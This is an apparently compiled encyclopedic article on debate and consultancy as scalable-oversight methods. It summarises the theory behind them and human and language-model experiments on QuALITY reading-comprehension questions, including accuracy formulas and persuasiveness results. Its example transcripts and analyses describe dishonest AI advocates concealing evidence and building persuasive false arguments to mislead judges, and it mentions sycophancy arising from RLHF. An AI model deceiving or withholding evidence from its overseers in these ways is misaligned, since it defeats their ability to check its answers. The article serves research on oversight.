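# Debate versus single-advocate consultancy in AI oversight experiments

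## What debate and consultancy are, and what comparing them measures

Debate and consultancy are procedures for getting a correct answer from an AI system that knows more than the person questioning it. In debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a less informed judge then picks one. In consultancy, the judge hears a single advocate defend an answer that the experimenter has assigned at random and that is wrong half the time. Since 2023, several research groups have tested both procedures, with people or language models in the roles, and compared how often the judge is right.

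Debate and consultancy belong to scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Such methods are needed because developers train current systems on human judgments of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model predicts people would rate highly.

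Training a model on human approval works as long as people can recognise a good output, which they often can even when they could not produce one. Someone who has no idea how to program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise one. But when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the rater to find, approval can reward answers that only look right.

### The debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed handling such cases by having AI systems argue with each other. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes both agents toward whatever wins. After training, an agent can give the answer it would have opened with, without running the debate.

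Their running example is choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. The judge sees only one path through it, but that path is good evidence if two strong opponents chose it. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score at the end.

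Irving and colleagues supported this intuition with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, a fast algorithm H replaces the judge, where "fast" means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question q.

- H answering alone, H(q), can solve the problems in the class called P.
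- If an agent proposes a solution x and H only checks it, the condition becomes ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that passes", and the class is NP.
- If a second agent may object with some y, the condition is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): Alice has a move that survives every reply Bob could make.

Each further exchange adds another quantifier. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

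A counting game shows how such a weak judge can settle hard questions. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. She splits again, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. After four splits, the dispute is down to a single number, say 9, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge has only had to add small numbers and check that 9 is 3 × 3. The same procedure works for ranges far too long for the judge to count.

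All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Where the claim holds, they hope the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Debate can fail in known ways. Bob wins the counting game because he can always find the false half, but Barnes and Christiano (2020) described a harder case, which they called obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) summarises these as cases where the dishonest side builds a chain of argument so long and complicated that the honest side cannot produce a short rebuttal. Under the theory, the honest debater might also have to simulate an exponential number of computation steps. *Scalable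 AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

The experiments differ from the original 2018 game in two ways. First, agents in the original game choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides, so one advocate must defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues recommended this for testing, reasoning that if an honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it. Second, debate was meant as a training method, but most of the experiments don't train anyone to debate. They use people or already trained models, run the arguments once, and measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer,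 as a proxy for how good a training signal the judge would provide.

### Consultancy and its even odds

An accuracy figure for debate means little without a comparison, so Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge sees a question and two answers, one of them correct. A single expert, the consultant, argues for an answer chosen by coin toss. Judge and consultant take turns, so the judge can ask questions and challenge weak points. In this first version, the consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a single debater, which kept the total amount of argument equal between the two procedures.

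Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, one non-expert deals with one expert whose word they cannot trust. If the people rating a model cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains the model to sound truthful, and it can become dishonest without anyone intending it. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is an early case. In consultancy, the dishonesty is deliberate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in an interaction with the same structure. Using a coin toss to decide whether the consultant argues for the right answer is artificial, though, because a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time.

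A coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends so that consultancy, like debate, starts from even odds. In a debate, one debater always defends the correct answer and the other the wrong one, so the judge can't infer anything from the fact that someone is defending an answer. If a consultant defended the correct answer 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing, without reading a word. Roger argues in *Open consultancy* (2024) that random assignment makes consultancy too easy to beat and that an advocate free to choose its answer is a stronger baseline. In a comment on that post, one of the 2023 experimenters made the even-odds argument and added that a high starting point leaves any supervision method little room to show an effect.

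Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate the extreme case of the shortcut with an imaginary protocol named OpenTrust. The AI can choose any answer, and the judge always believes it. If the model is mostly truthful and the judge is weak, OpenTrust would outscore any real oversight method, even though it provides no oversight.

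Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that using as many wrong consultants as right ones also gives an experiment equal power to detect differences in both kinds of case. They add that this design cannot show what happens when a judge leans toward the model's answer because they know the model is usually right.

### The accuracy formula

Let a be how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is correct, and b how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong. With a correct consultant the judge gets the question right by accepting, which happens at rate a. With a wrong consultant the judge gets it right by refusing, at rate 1 − b. Each case makes up half the questions, so

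consultancy accuracy = ½(a + 1 − b).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compute consultancy accuracy by running every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for each side, and averaging the two results.

The same expression rearranges to ½ + ½(a − b), so the judge's score depends only on the difference between a and b. A judge who always believes the consultant (a = b = 1) and one who never does (a = b = 0) both score 50%.

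In an invented example, a judge hears 200 consultancies, 100 with a correct consultant and 100 with a wrong one. The judge accepts 90 of the correct answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so a = 0.90 and b = 0.50. The judge is therefore right 90 times in the first group and 50 times in the second, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%. With a more persuasive consultant, the judge accepts 98 of the correct answers and 78 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls to ½(0.98 + 0.22) = 60%, because the judge accepts 8 more correct answers but also 28 more wrong ones.

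A single rate is enough to describe debate, because a judge who accepts one debater's answer rejects the other's. In consultancy, a and b come from separate conversations, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out, so they need not add up to one. A judge can find the case for the right answer persuasive in one conversation and the case for the wrong answer just as persuasive in another.

### What the advocates have that the judge lacks

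Debate and consultancy experiments bear on oversight only if the advocates have an advantage over the judge. That was hard to arrange in 2018, because AI systems were mostly weaker than people. Irving and colleagues suggested substituting extra knowledge for better reasoning by showing the advocates something the judge cannot see. In their own small test, two programs were shown a handwritten digit and revealed its pixels to the judge one at a time. The programs could not misreport a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones.

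This kind of gap is called an information asymmetry. Later work usually studies it with extractive tasks, which are questions about a text, often a short story, that only the advocates can read and quote from. Software checks that each quote appears word for word in the text, so the judge has one kind of evidence that no advocate can fake. Debate needs some evidence like this, because two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if neither can show the coin.

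The other kind is a capability gap, in which everybody sees the same material but the advocates reason better or know more. Experiments test this with closed tasks, which are questions with answer options and no source text. Facts that a model remembers from training count as capability here, because the experimenter has hidden nothing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) argues that experiments should ideally use gaps in several capabilities, since superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and not just in what they have read. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that access to a story is a limited notion of expertise. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add a third kind of gap, in which the advocates have a tool, such as a calculator, that the judge lacks.

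Hiding the story from the judge is the more convenient of the two main designs, and experimenters can be sure the gap is there. But it is less like the case that worries people, in which a supervisor has every relevant page and still cannot follow the reasoning.

### Two comparisons with different meanings

Two further reference points involve no advocate. In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two options and picks one, which shows how well the judge does without help. Khan and colleagues call this the "naive" judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it "QA without article". On extractive tasks, the judge can also answer after reading the full story, which gives a rough ceiling for what the advocates could convey. Closed tasks have no full-text comparison because there is no text for the judge to read.

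If the hypothetical judge who scores 70% in consultancy scored 80% in debate, we would still need a number that consultancy does not provide to tell whether debate had achieved anything.

| Invented judge accuracy | Hidden story | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 50% | 80% |
| Consultancy | 70% | 70% |
| Debate | 80% | 80% |
| Debate minus consultancy | +10 points | +10 points |
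| Debate minus direct answering | +30 points | 0 points |

In the right-hand column, the judge would get 80% right alone. A consultant raises that to 90% when arguing for the correct answer and lowers it to 50% when arguing for the wrong one, and on average the judge does worse than alone. Debate only brings the judge back to 80%. Someone who read only the fourth row would think debate was equally useful in both columns.

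The difference between debate and consultancy results measures how much an opponent helps a judge who will hear from a possibly dishonest expert either way. The comparison holds the amount of argument roughly constant, and on extractive tasks the consultant can quote the hidden text just as the debaters can. This makes it the natural comparison for a researcher choosing between these two ways of using untrusted advocates.

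The difference in accuracy between debate and direct answering measures whether the judge gained from hearing the advocates. On a closed task this is a demanding test, since any gain has to come from argument. It is much easier to pass on an extractive task, because a judge answering alone has seen none of the story and part of the gain is just the information in the quotes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call direct answering a weak baseline for this reason. Kenton and colleagues therefore set a higher standard for strong evidence, which is that judges should be clearly more accurate with debate than when answering directly and, where there is a hidden text, at least as accurate as a judge who has read it.

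## Human debaters and a hidden story: the New York University experiment

The first experiments in this line of research used people as debaters because the language models of the time argued too poorly for a useful test. Researchers at New York University ran three such experiments on the same set of reading-comprehension questions. Debate did not help the judges in the first two. For the third, Michael and colleagues changed the design and added consultancy, and their judges were right ten percentage points more often with debate than with a consultant.

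### Questions that skimming does not answer

All three experiments took their questions from a dataset called QuALITY. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to read texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words and write multiple-choice questions about them. Most of the texts are fiction, largely science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books.

Two groups of people then checked each question. One group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer, while the other read the whole text with no time limit. Questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong went into a subset called QuALITY-HARD, which contains 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. Pang and colleagues later gave a sample of questions to new readers, also with no time limit. The majority vote of three such readers matched the official answer 93.5% of the time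 overall and 89.1% of the time on the HARD questions.

An answer can be hard to find by skimming but easy to prove. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for language models that process long texts, reports that extracting the right paragraphs is enough to answer most QuALITY questions. A judge who has never read the story can therefore often decide correctly if someone shows them the right passage.

### Two null results

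In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had 14 freelance writers read the stories and argue for one of two answers, the correct one or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotes. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong.

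The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the full story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with the writers' quotes, or the story with both the quotes and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong option. Across these groups, judges scored 62.5% to 70.2% with only the story, 72.3% to 74.0% with the quotes, and 67.7% to 71.7% with both the quotes and the arguments. Quotes helped in every group, and adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points. The researchers interpreted this as showing that the arguments had no clear effect. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them.

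One possible explanation was that the two writers never responded to each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore paid writers to rebut the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges decided once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain. When the payments made abstaining worthwhile only for judges who were less than 60% certain, judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time at both points. Judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time at first and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant, and no benefit appeared with a stronger incentive to abstain. Weak writing is an unlikely cause, since the researchers rated a sample of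 the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average.

Neither experiment included consultancy. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw the arguments with judges who had only the same story and quotes, so they measured what arguments add to evidence the judge already has. This is a harder test than a comparison with direct answering.

### Judges who never see the story

Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who could skim the story had paid little attention to the arguments. In their own experiment, judges saw only the parts of the story that the advocates quoted. Judges could also ask questions between rounds and decide when to stop. A debater who lied therefore always risked another round in which the opponent could expose the lie. Because the judges had less access to the story and the researchers chose the questions differently, accuracy figures from this experiment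 are not comparable with those of Parrish and colleagues.

The researchers used only HARD questions about science-fiction stories, and only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They left out questions that readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context. Of the three wrong options, they kept the one that readers had most often named as the best distractor.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

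The judge starts each session by stating how likely each answer is. In 91% of debates, this estimate was between 45% and 55%, so judges learned almost nothing from the question alone. The two debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, and take turns after that. Each debater can write 750 characters per round, of which 250 can be verified quotes. A consultant can write 1,500 characters, of which 500 can be quotes. The average story has about 27,700 characters, so the quotes from one round can reveal at most 1.8% of it. After each round, the judge updates the probabilities and decides whether to continue.

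When the session ends, the judge receives a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who gives the correct answer 99% loses almost nothing, one who says 50% scores −1, and one who gives it only 1% scores about −6.6. On average, judges score best under this rule by reporting what they really believe. The charge of 0.05 per round discourages them from continuing until they have read most of the story. At 90% confidence, another round is worth its cost if it can raise that confidence by two points.

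A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave their answer. The score included no penalty for length, so a debater who expected to lose had no reason to hurry. Everyone's average score appeared on a leaderboard, but the judges' hourly pay did not depend on it.

The researchers also ran both procedures with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in place of the human advocates. They included two sample sessions in its instructions but did not train it to debate. All the judges were human.

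### Accuracy, length and confidence

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
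| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the advocates were human (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 as the advocate, they were 2 points less accurate with debate, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment had no direct-answering condition, but judges started out close to 50–50, so human debate must have gained roughly 34 points over direct answering. Nobody ran a condition in which judges saw the quotes without the arguments, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

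Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for human consultants, so the amount quoted does not explain why debate beat consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more believable when the opponent fails to refute it, even without a quote. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has little reason to believe a claim without a supporting quote. Debates were also only 68% as long as consultancies.

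Judges in human debates were still less accurate than someone with the full story could be. After each session, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called about 10% of the questions fully arguable and thought the official answer was wrong in about 3%. Treating the arguable questions as coin tosses, the researchers estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%, 8.5 points above the judges' accuracy in human debates. The true ceiling may be higher, because a reader can sometimes guess the intended answer while disagreeing with it. Judges also differed considerably in skill. The two best made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

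The average score is below −1 in every condition except human debate. In the other three, judges would on average have scored better by declaring 50–50 at the start and stopping. They were right more often than chance, but each extra round carried a penalty, and they lost many points when they were confident and wrong.

Calibration error measures how far judges' stated confidence differs from their accuracy. The researchers sorted judgments by confidence into bands of ten percentage points, compared each band's confidence with how often its judgments were right, and averaged the differences. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

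In a talk that December, co-author Samuel Bowman called the results partly reassuring and partly worrying. The participants had practised for several hours a week over several months, but judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, according to Bowman (2023) in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

### Honest and dishonest consultants

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and overall accuracy was 74%. If half the consultants were honest, accuracy in consultancy was ½(a + 1 − b), where a is the rate at which the judge accepted correct answers and b is the rate for wrong answers. Since b was 0.40, a must have been about 0.88, because ½(0.88 + 0.60) = 0.74.

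Judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. So a = 0.74 and b = 0.13, and the formula gives ½(0.74 + 0.87) = 0.805, consistent with the 80% the researchers report.

Judges believed GPT-4 less than they believed human consultants. They accepted its correct answers about 14 points less often and its wrong answers 27 points less often, so their accuracy rose. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges could sometimes catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to make a good case for the other side, and either was a strong sign that it was defending a wrong answer. When GPT-4 was honest, judges saw no such sign, but they could never be sure that one wouldn't appear in the next round. Michael and colleagues add that GPT-4 may be bad at lying partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest.

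Debate improved judges' accuracy only in comparison with dishonest consultants. Judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest human consultant, 60% with a dishonest one, and 84% in debate. Debate was therefore 4 points worse than an honest consultant and 24 points better than a dishonest one. The ten-point advantage is the average of those two differences, so it depends on the coin toss that makes half the consultants dishonest.

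### Why judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer. They labelled the causes of each mistake, and a session could have several. The percentages they report imply about 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies.

In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The researchers illustrate this with two transcripts about a spy story, *The Cool War*. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

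In the debate, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability after the opening statements. The honest debater then quoted a passage, set after the sale, in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

The consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven rounds, relying mostly on Pashkov's remark that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge suspected something was missing and asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been caught with the weapons, but left out the planted invoice. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

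Debates led judges to wrong answers for other reasons. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Judges ended 25% after a single round, before either debater could answer the other, and another 8% immediately after changing their mind. Requiring one more round in such cases would be an easy fix. In 13%, the question was flawed, for example because its official answer was plainly wrong.

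Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters will miss less evidence, while consultancy should get worse, because skilled consultants will hide evidence better. The claim about consultancy is easier to accept, since greater skill in debate also helps the dishonest side, as the researchers acknowledge. Their dishonest debaters may also have overlooked strategies that would have fooled the judges. In addition, the researchers labeled about 50 sessions using their own judgment, so a difference of a few percentage points between categories amounts to a single session.

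### How secure the ten-point gap is

The p-value of 0.04 is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. With 24 errors in 154 debates and 25 errors in 96 consultancies, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points. If one more consultancy had ended with the right answer, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

The test also assumes that the sessions were independent, which they weren't. The researchers used several questions from each story, ran some questions more than once, and had the same people judge many sessions. They checked whether particular stories or questions largely determined who won, and found little sign that they did. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between judges. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained significant, but only just (p = 0.049).

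The researchers also did not collect data for the four conditions at the same time. They began debates in February 2023, developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. By the time regular feedback sessions started, participants had plenty of practice with human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. That may have made consultancy look worse than it would have if judges had been equally practised at both. But the judges also had more general experience by the summer, which would favour consultancy. The checks on judge skill do not remove either effect.

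It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond short stories. A year later, lead author Julian Michael still took the experiment as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but he stressed in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) that it covered a single domain. A story also limits how much there is to argue about. Bowman pointed out that debaters who keep quoting will eventually show the judge the whole text, and the judge can then ignore the arguments and read it.

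The claim about skill has the least support. Replacing GPT-4 with human advocates raised debate accuracy from 78% to 84% and lowered consultancy accuracy from 80% to 74%, which fits the prediction, but neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human one. GPT-4 was also a poor debater in ways that have little to do with persuasion. It used barely a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. In its debate about *The Cool War*, both sides kept returning to the same line about disturbances near the United States. A better test would compare advocates of the same kind who differ in persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues ran such a test on the same dataset, with language models as debaters.

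## Language-model debaters and a hidden story: what happens as advocates grow more persuasive

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and consultants and varied how persuasive they were. Judges became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did. The experiments ran from November 2023 to January 2024, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so the results describe models much weaker than today's.

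### Three rounds and sixteen drafts

The questions again came from the science-fiction stories in QuALITY, and the judge again saw only the parts of the story that the advocates quoted. Every session lasted three rounds, whereas Michael and colleagues had let judges stop when they liked. A debater could write 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument in either procedure. The two debaters wrote at the same time in each round, having seen only the earlier rounds. They were told to make a case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second, and answer criticism in the third.

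One debate was about a character named Teena, who goes hiking with her friend Eddie. The correct answer was that they look for uranium and have lunch, and the wrong one was that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the way. The dishonest debater quoted Eddie's explanation of isotopes word for word, so the quote passed the software check. The honest debater then quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is, and pointed out that this conversation took place over dinner, after the hike. A judge who heard only the dishonest debater would have had little reason to doubt the wrong answer.

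To make the advocates more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-N sampling. With N = 16, a debater writes 16 versions of its next argument. A second model, which cannot see the story, reads each version alongside a stock reply from the opponent and estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate. In one example, two versions scored about 99.98% and 95%, so the debater used the first. The method needs no training or answer key, so it is an easier substitute for training models to win debates, as other researchers have done.

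GPT-4 Turbo was also the main model judge. It favoured longer arguments, and its verdict sometimes changed when the two answers swapped places. The researchers therefore enforced the word limits strictly and had it judge every transcript twice, once in each order.

The researchers hired 30 people as human judges and kept 21, choosing those who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well. They did not select by accuracy, because they wanted a procedure that works without an answer key. In the main test, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions and never learned whether they had been right.

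### Accuracy with human and model judges

| | Human judges | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | not run | 92.5% |
| Debate minus consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |
| Debate minus direct answering | 28 points | 28 points |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over direct answering for both human and model judges. The human difference is approximate, because the 60% accuracy for direct answering comes from a separate run with 24 questions.

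The gap between debate and consultancy was more than twice as large for GPT-4 Turbo as for people, because consultancy barely helped GPT-4 Turbo. By the accuracy formula, its consultancy score of 54% means it accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 56 points for people.

Debate closed about 62% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy without help and its accuracy with the full story, while consultancy closed about 13%. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had the full story. They expected such readers to score at least 89%, the accuracy Pang and colleagues had measured on the HARD questions, because Khan and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

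The human figures combine two versions of each procedure. In the static version, people read a finished transcript, in which GPT-4 Turbo had questioned the consultant. In the interactive version, people could ask their own questions between rounds. People were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions (static, p = 0.001; interactive, p = 0.048).

Being able to ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debate, so the weaker interactive result suggests that people did somewhat better with a consultant they could question than with one they couldn't. That result is also about as close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance as Michael and colleagues' was.

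Michael and colleagues had found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 was the debater. Best-of-N sampling can't fully explain the change, because Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 without it in their first trial with human judges. Accuracy across all their trials of static debate with GPT-4 models ranged from 86% to 92%, compared with 78% for GPT-4 debates in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Better instructions probably helped, since they told debaters to bring new quotes and attack the opponent's case, which GPT-4 had often failed to do in the earlier experiment. But the judges and questions also differed.

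### Win rates and Elo ratings

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so two debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides, and the researchers average the results. The debater that wins more than half the time is the more persuasive one. Like best-of-N sampling, this measure needs no answer key.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. To put all the debaters on one scale, the researchers used Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo developed for chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

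1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give a predicted win rate of 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives about 76%. The researchers looked for the ratings whose predictions came closest to the observed win rates.

The researchers rated 20 debaters built from four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, the last two from Anthropic. Some debaters used best-of-N sampling with different values of N. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which another model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. The researchers ran a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs debaters of similar standing, for four rounds. This took 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed to match every debater with every other. Each match covered 291 questions.

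In one match judged by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-8 sampling won 18% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-32. That result alone would imply a rating difference of about 260 points. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the same transcripts, the weaker debater won 30% of the time. Weaker judges generally distinguished less sharply between good and bad debaters.

Persuasiveness by itself does not tell us whether judges find the truth. Khan and colleagues therefore also gave each debater two separate ratings, one for when it defends the correct answer (E_C) and one for when it defends the wrong answer (E_I). If two copies of the same model debate each other, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. The formula then predicts a judge accuracy of

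1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400)).

So predicted accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If sampling raised both by 100 points, predicted accuracy would stay the same.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with a higher overall rating. Copies of each model then debated each other on 400 different questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged more accurately when the debaters had higher ratings. The pattern also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, although both were less accurate.

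Raising N for a single model, either GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 2.1, increased both its win rate and the judge's accuracy. Sampling selects among arguments and does not improve the model's reading of the story, so this result is harder to explain by better reading. Most of the variation in persuasiveness, however, came from the choice of model, and better models may simply read the story better.

With consultants, by contrast, best-of-N sampling lowered judge accuracy. It increased the win rate of consultants defending wrong answers more than that of consultants defending correct ones.

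Some of that fall is a matter of arithmetic. Let w be the consultant's average win rate over correct and wrong answers, so that w = ½(a + b), where a and b are again the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. Substituting for b in the accuracy formula gives an accuracy of ½ + a − w. Since a cannot exceed 1,

consultancy accuracy ≤ 1.5 − w.

A consultant who wins 80% of the time therefore limits the judge to 70% accuracy. Debate has no such limit, because when copies of one model debate each other, one wins and the other loses, so their average win rate is 50% however persuasive the model is. The debate result is more informative, since a sufficiently persuasive consultant was bound to lower accuracy but nothing guaranteed that more persuasive debaters would raise it.

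Khan and colleagues suggest that sampling helped dishonest consultants most because RLHF had left the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Selecting among many drafts could turn up deceptive arguments that the models would not normally produce. Early versions of the advocates also sometimes conceded that their assigned answer was wrong, even when told not to, and the researchers spent much of their preparation on instructions that reduced these concessions. Fewer concessions would make a dishonest consultant more convincing, so this may be part of the same effect.

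A dishonest debater would also benefit from conceding less and finding better deceptions, but its opponent is improving too. The researchers attribute the rise in accuracy to debaters improving more at defending the correct answer than the wrong one. A likely cause of this difference is that the story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer. More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotes, and in a separate test judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

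Other studies offer some support for the idea that truth is easier for models to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, although arguing against their beliefs could lead them to write more elaborate, higher-quality arguments. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which tested models that work with both images and text, found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Many of the consultants convinced the judge far more often than they were right.

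### How far the persuasiveness result reaches

There is much less evidence from human judges than from models. Khan and colleagues also gave people debates by two less persuasive debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 sampling (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). People judged these debates less accurately than those by GPT-4 Turbo (rated 141), but their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker debaters, despite the 139-point gap between them. The researchers concluded that people and language models find different things persuasive. The comparison covers only three debaters, tested on different sets of questions, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

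The results also depended on which model rated the drafts. In the main experiments, GPT-4 Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates. When the researchers selected arguments with GPT-4's base model, a version without RLHF, judge accuracy fell and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy weakened.

Sampling is also a mild form of optimisation. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gains in persuasiveness levelled off at 16 drafts. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) optimised harder by evolving the instructions given to debaters, who again argued about hidden QuALITY stories. In each of 20 generations, the researchers kept the more persuasive half of the instructions and had a model write variations on them. More persuasive instructions correlated with higher judge accuracy (0.89), but that figure comes from a small model and only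 ten questions. The set also included instructions that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which may account for part of the correlation.

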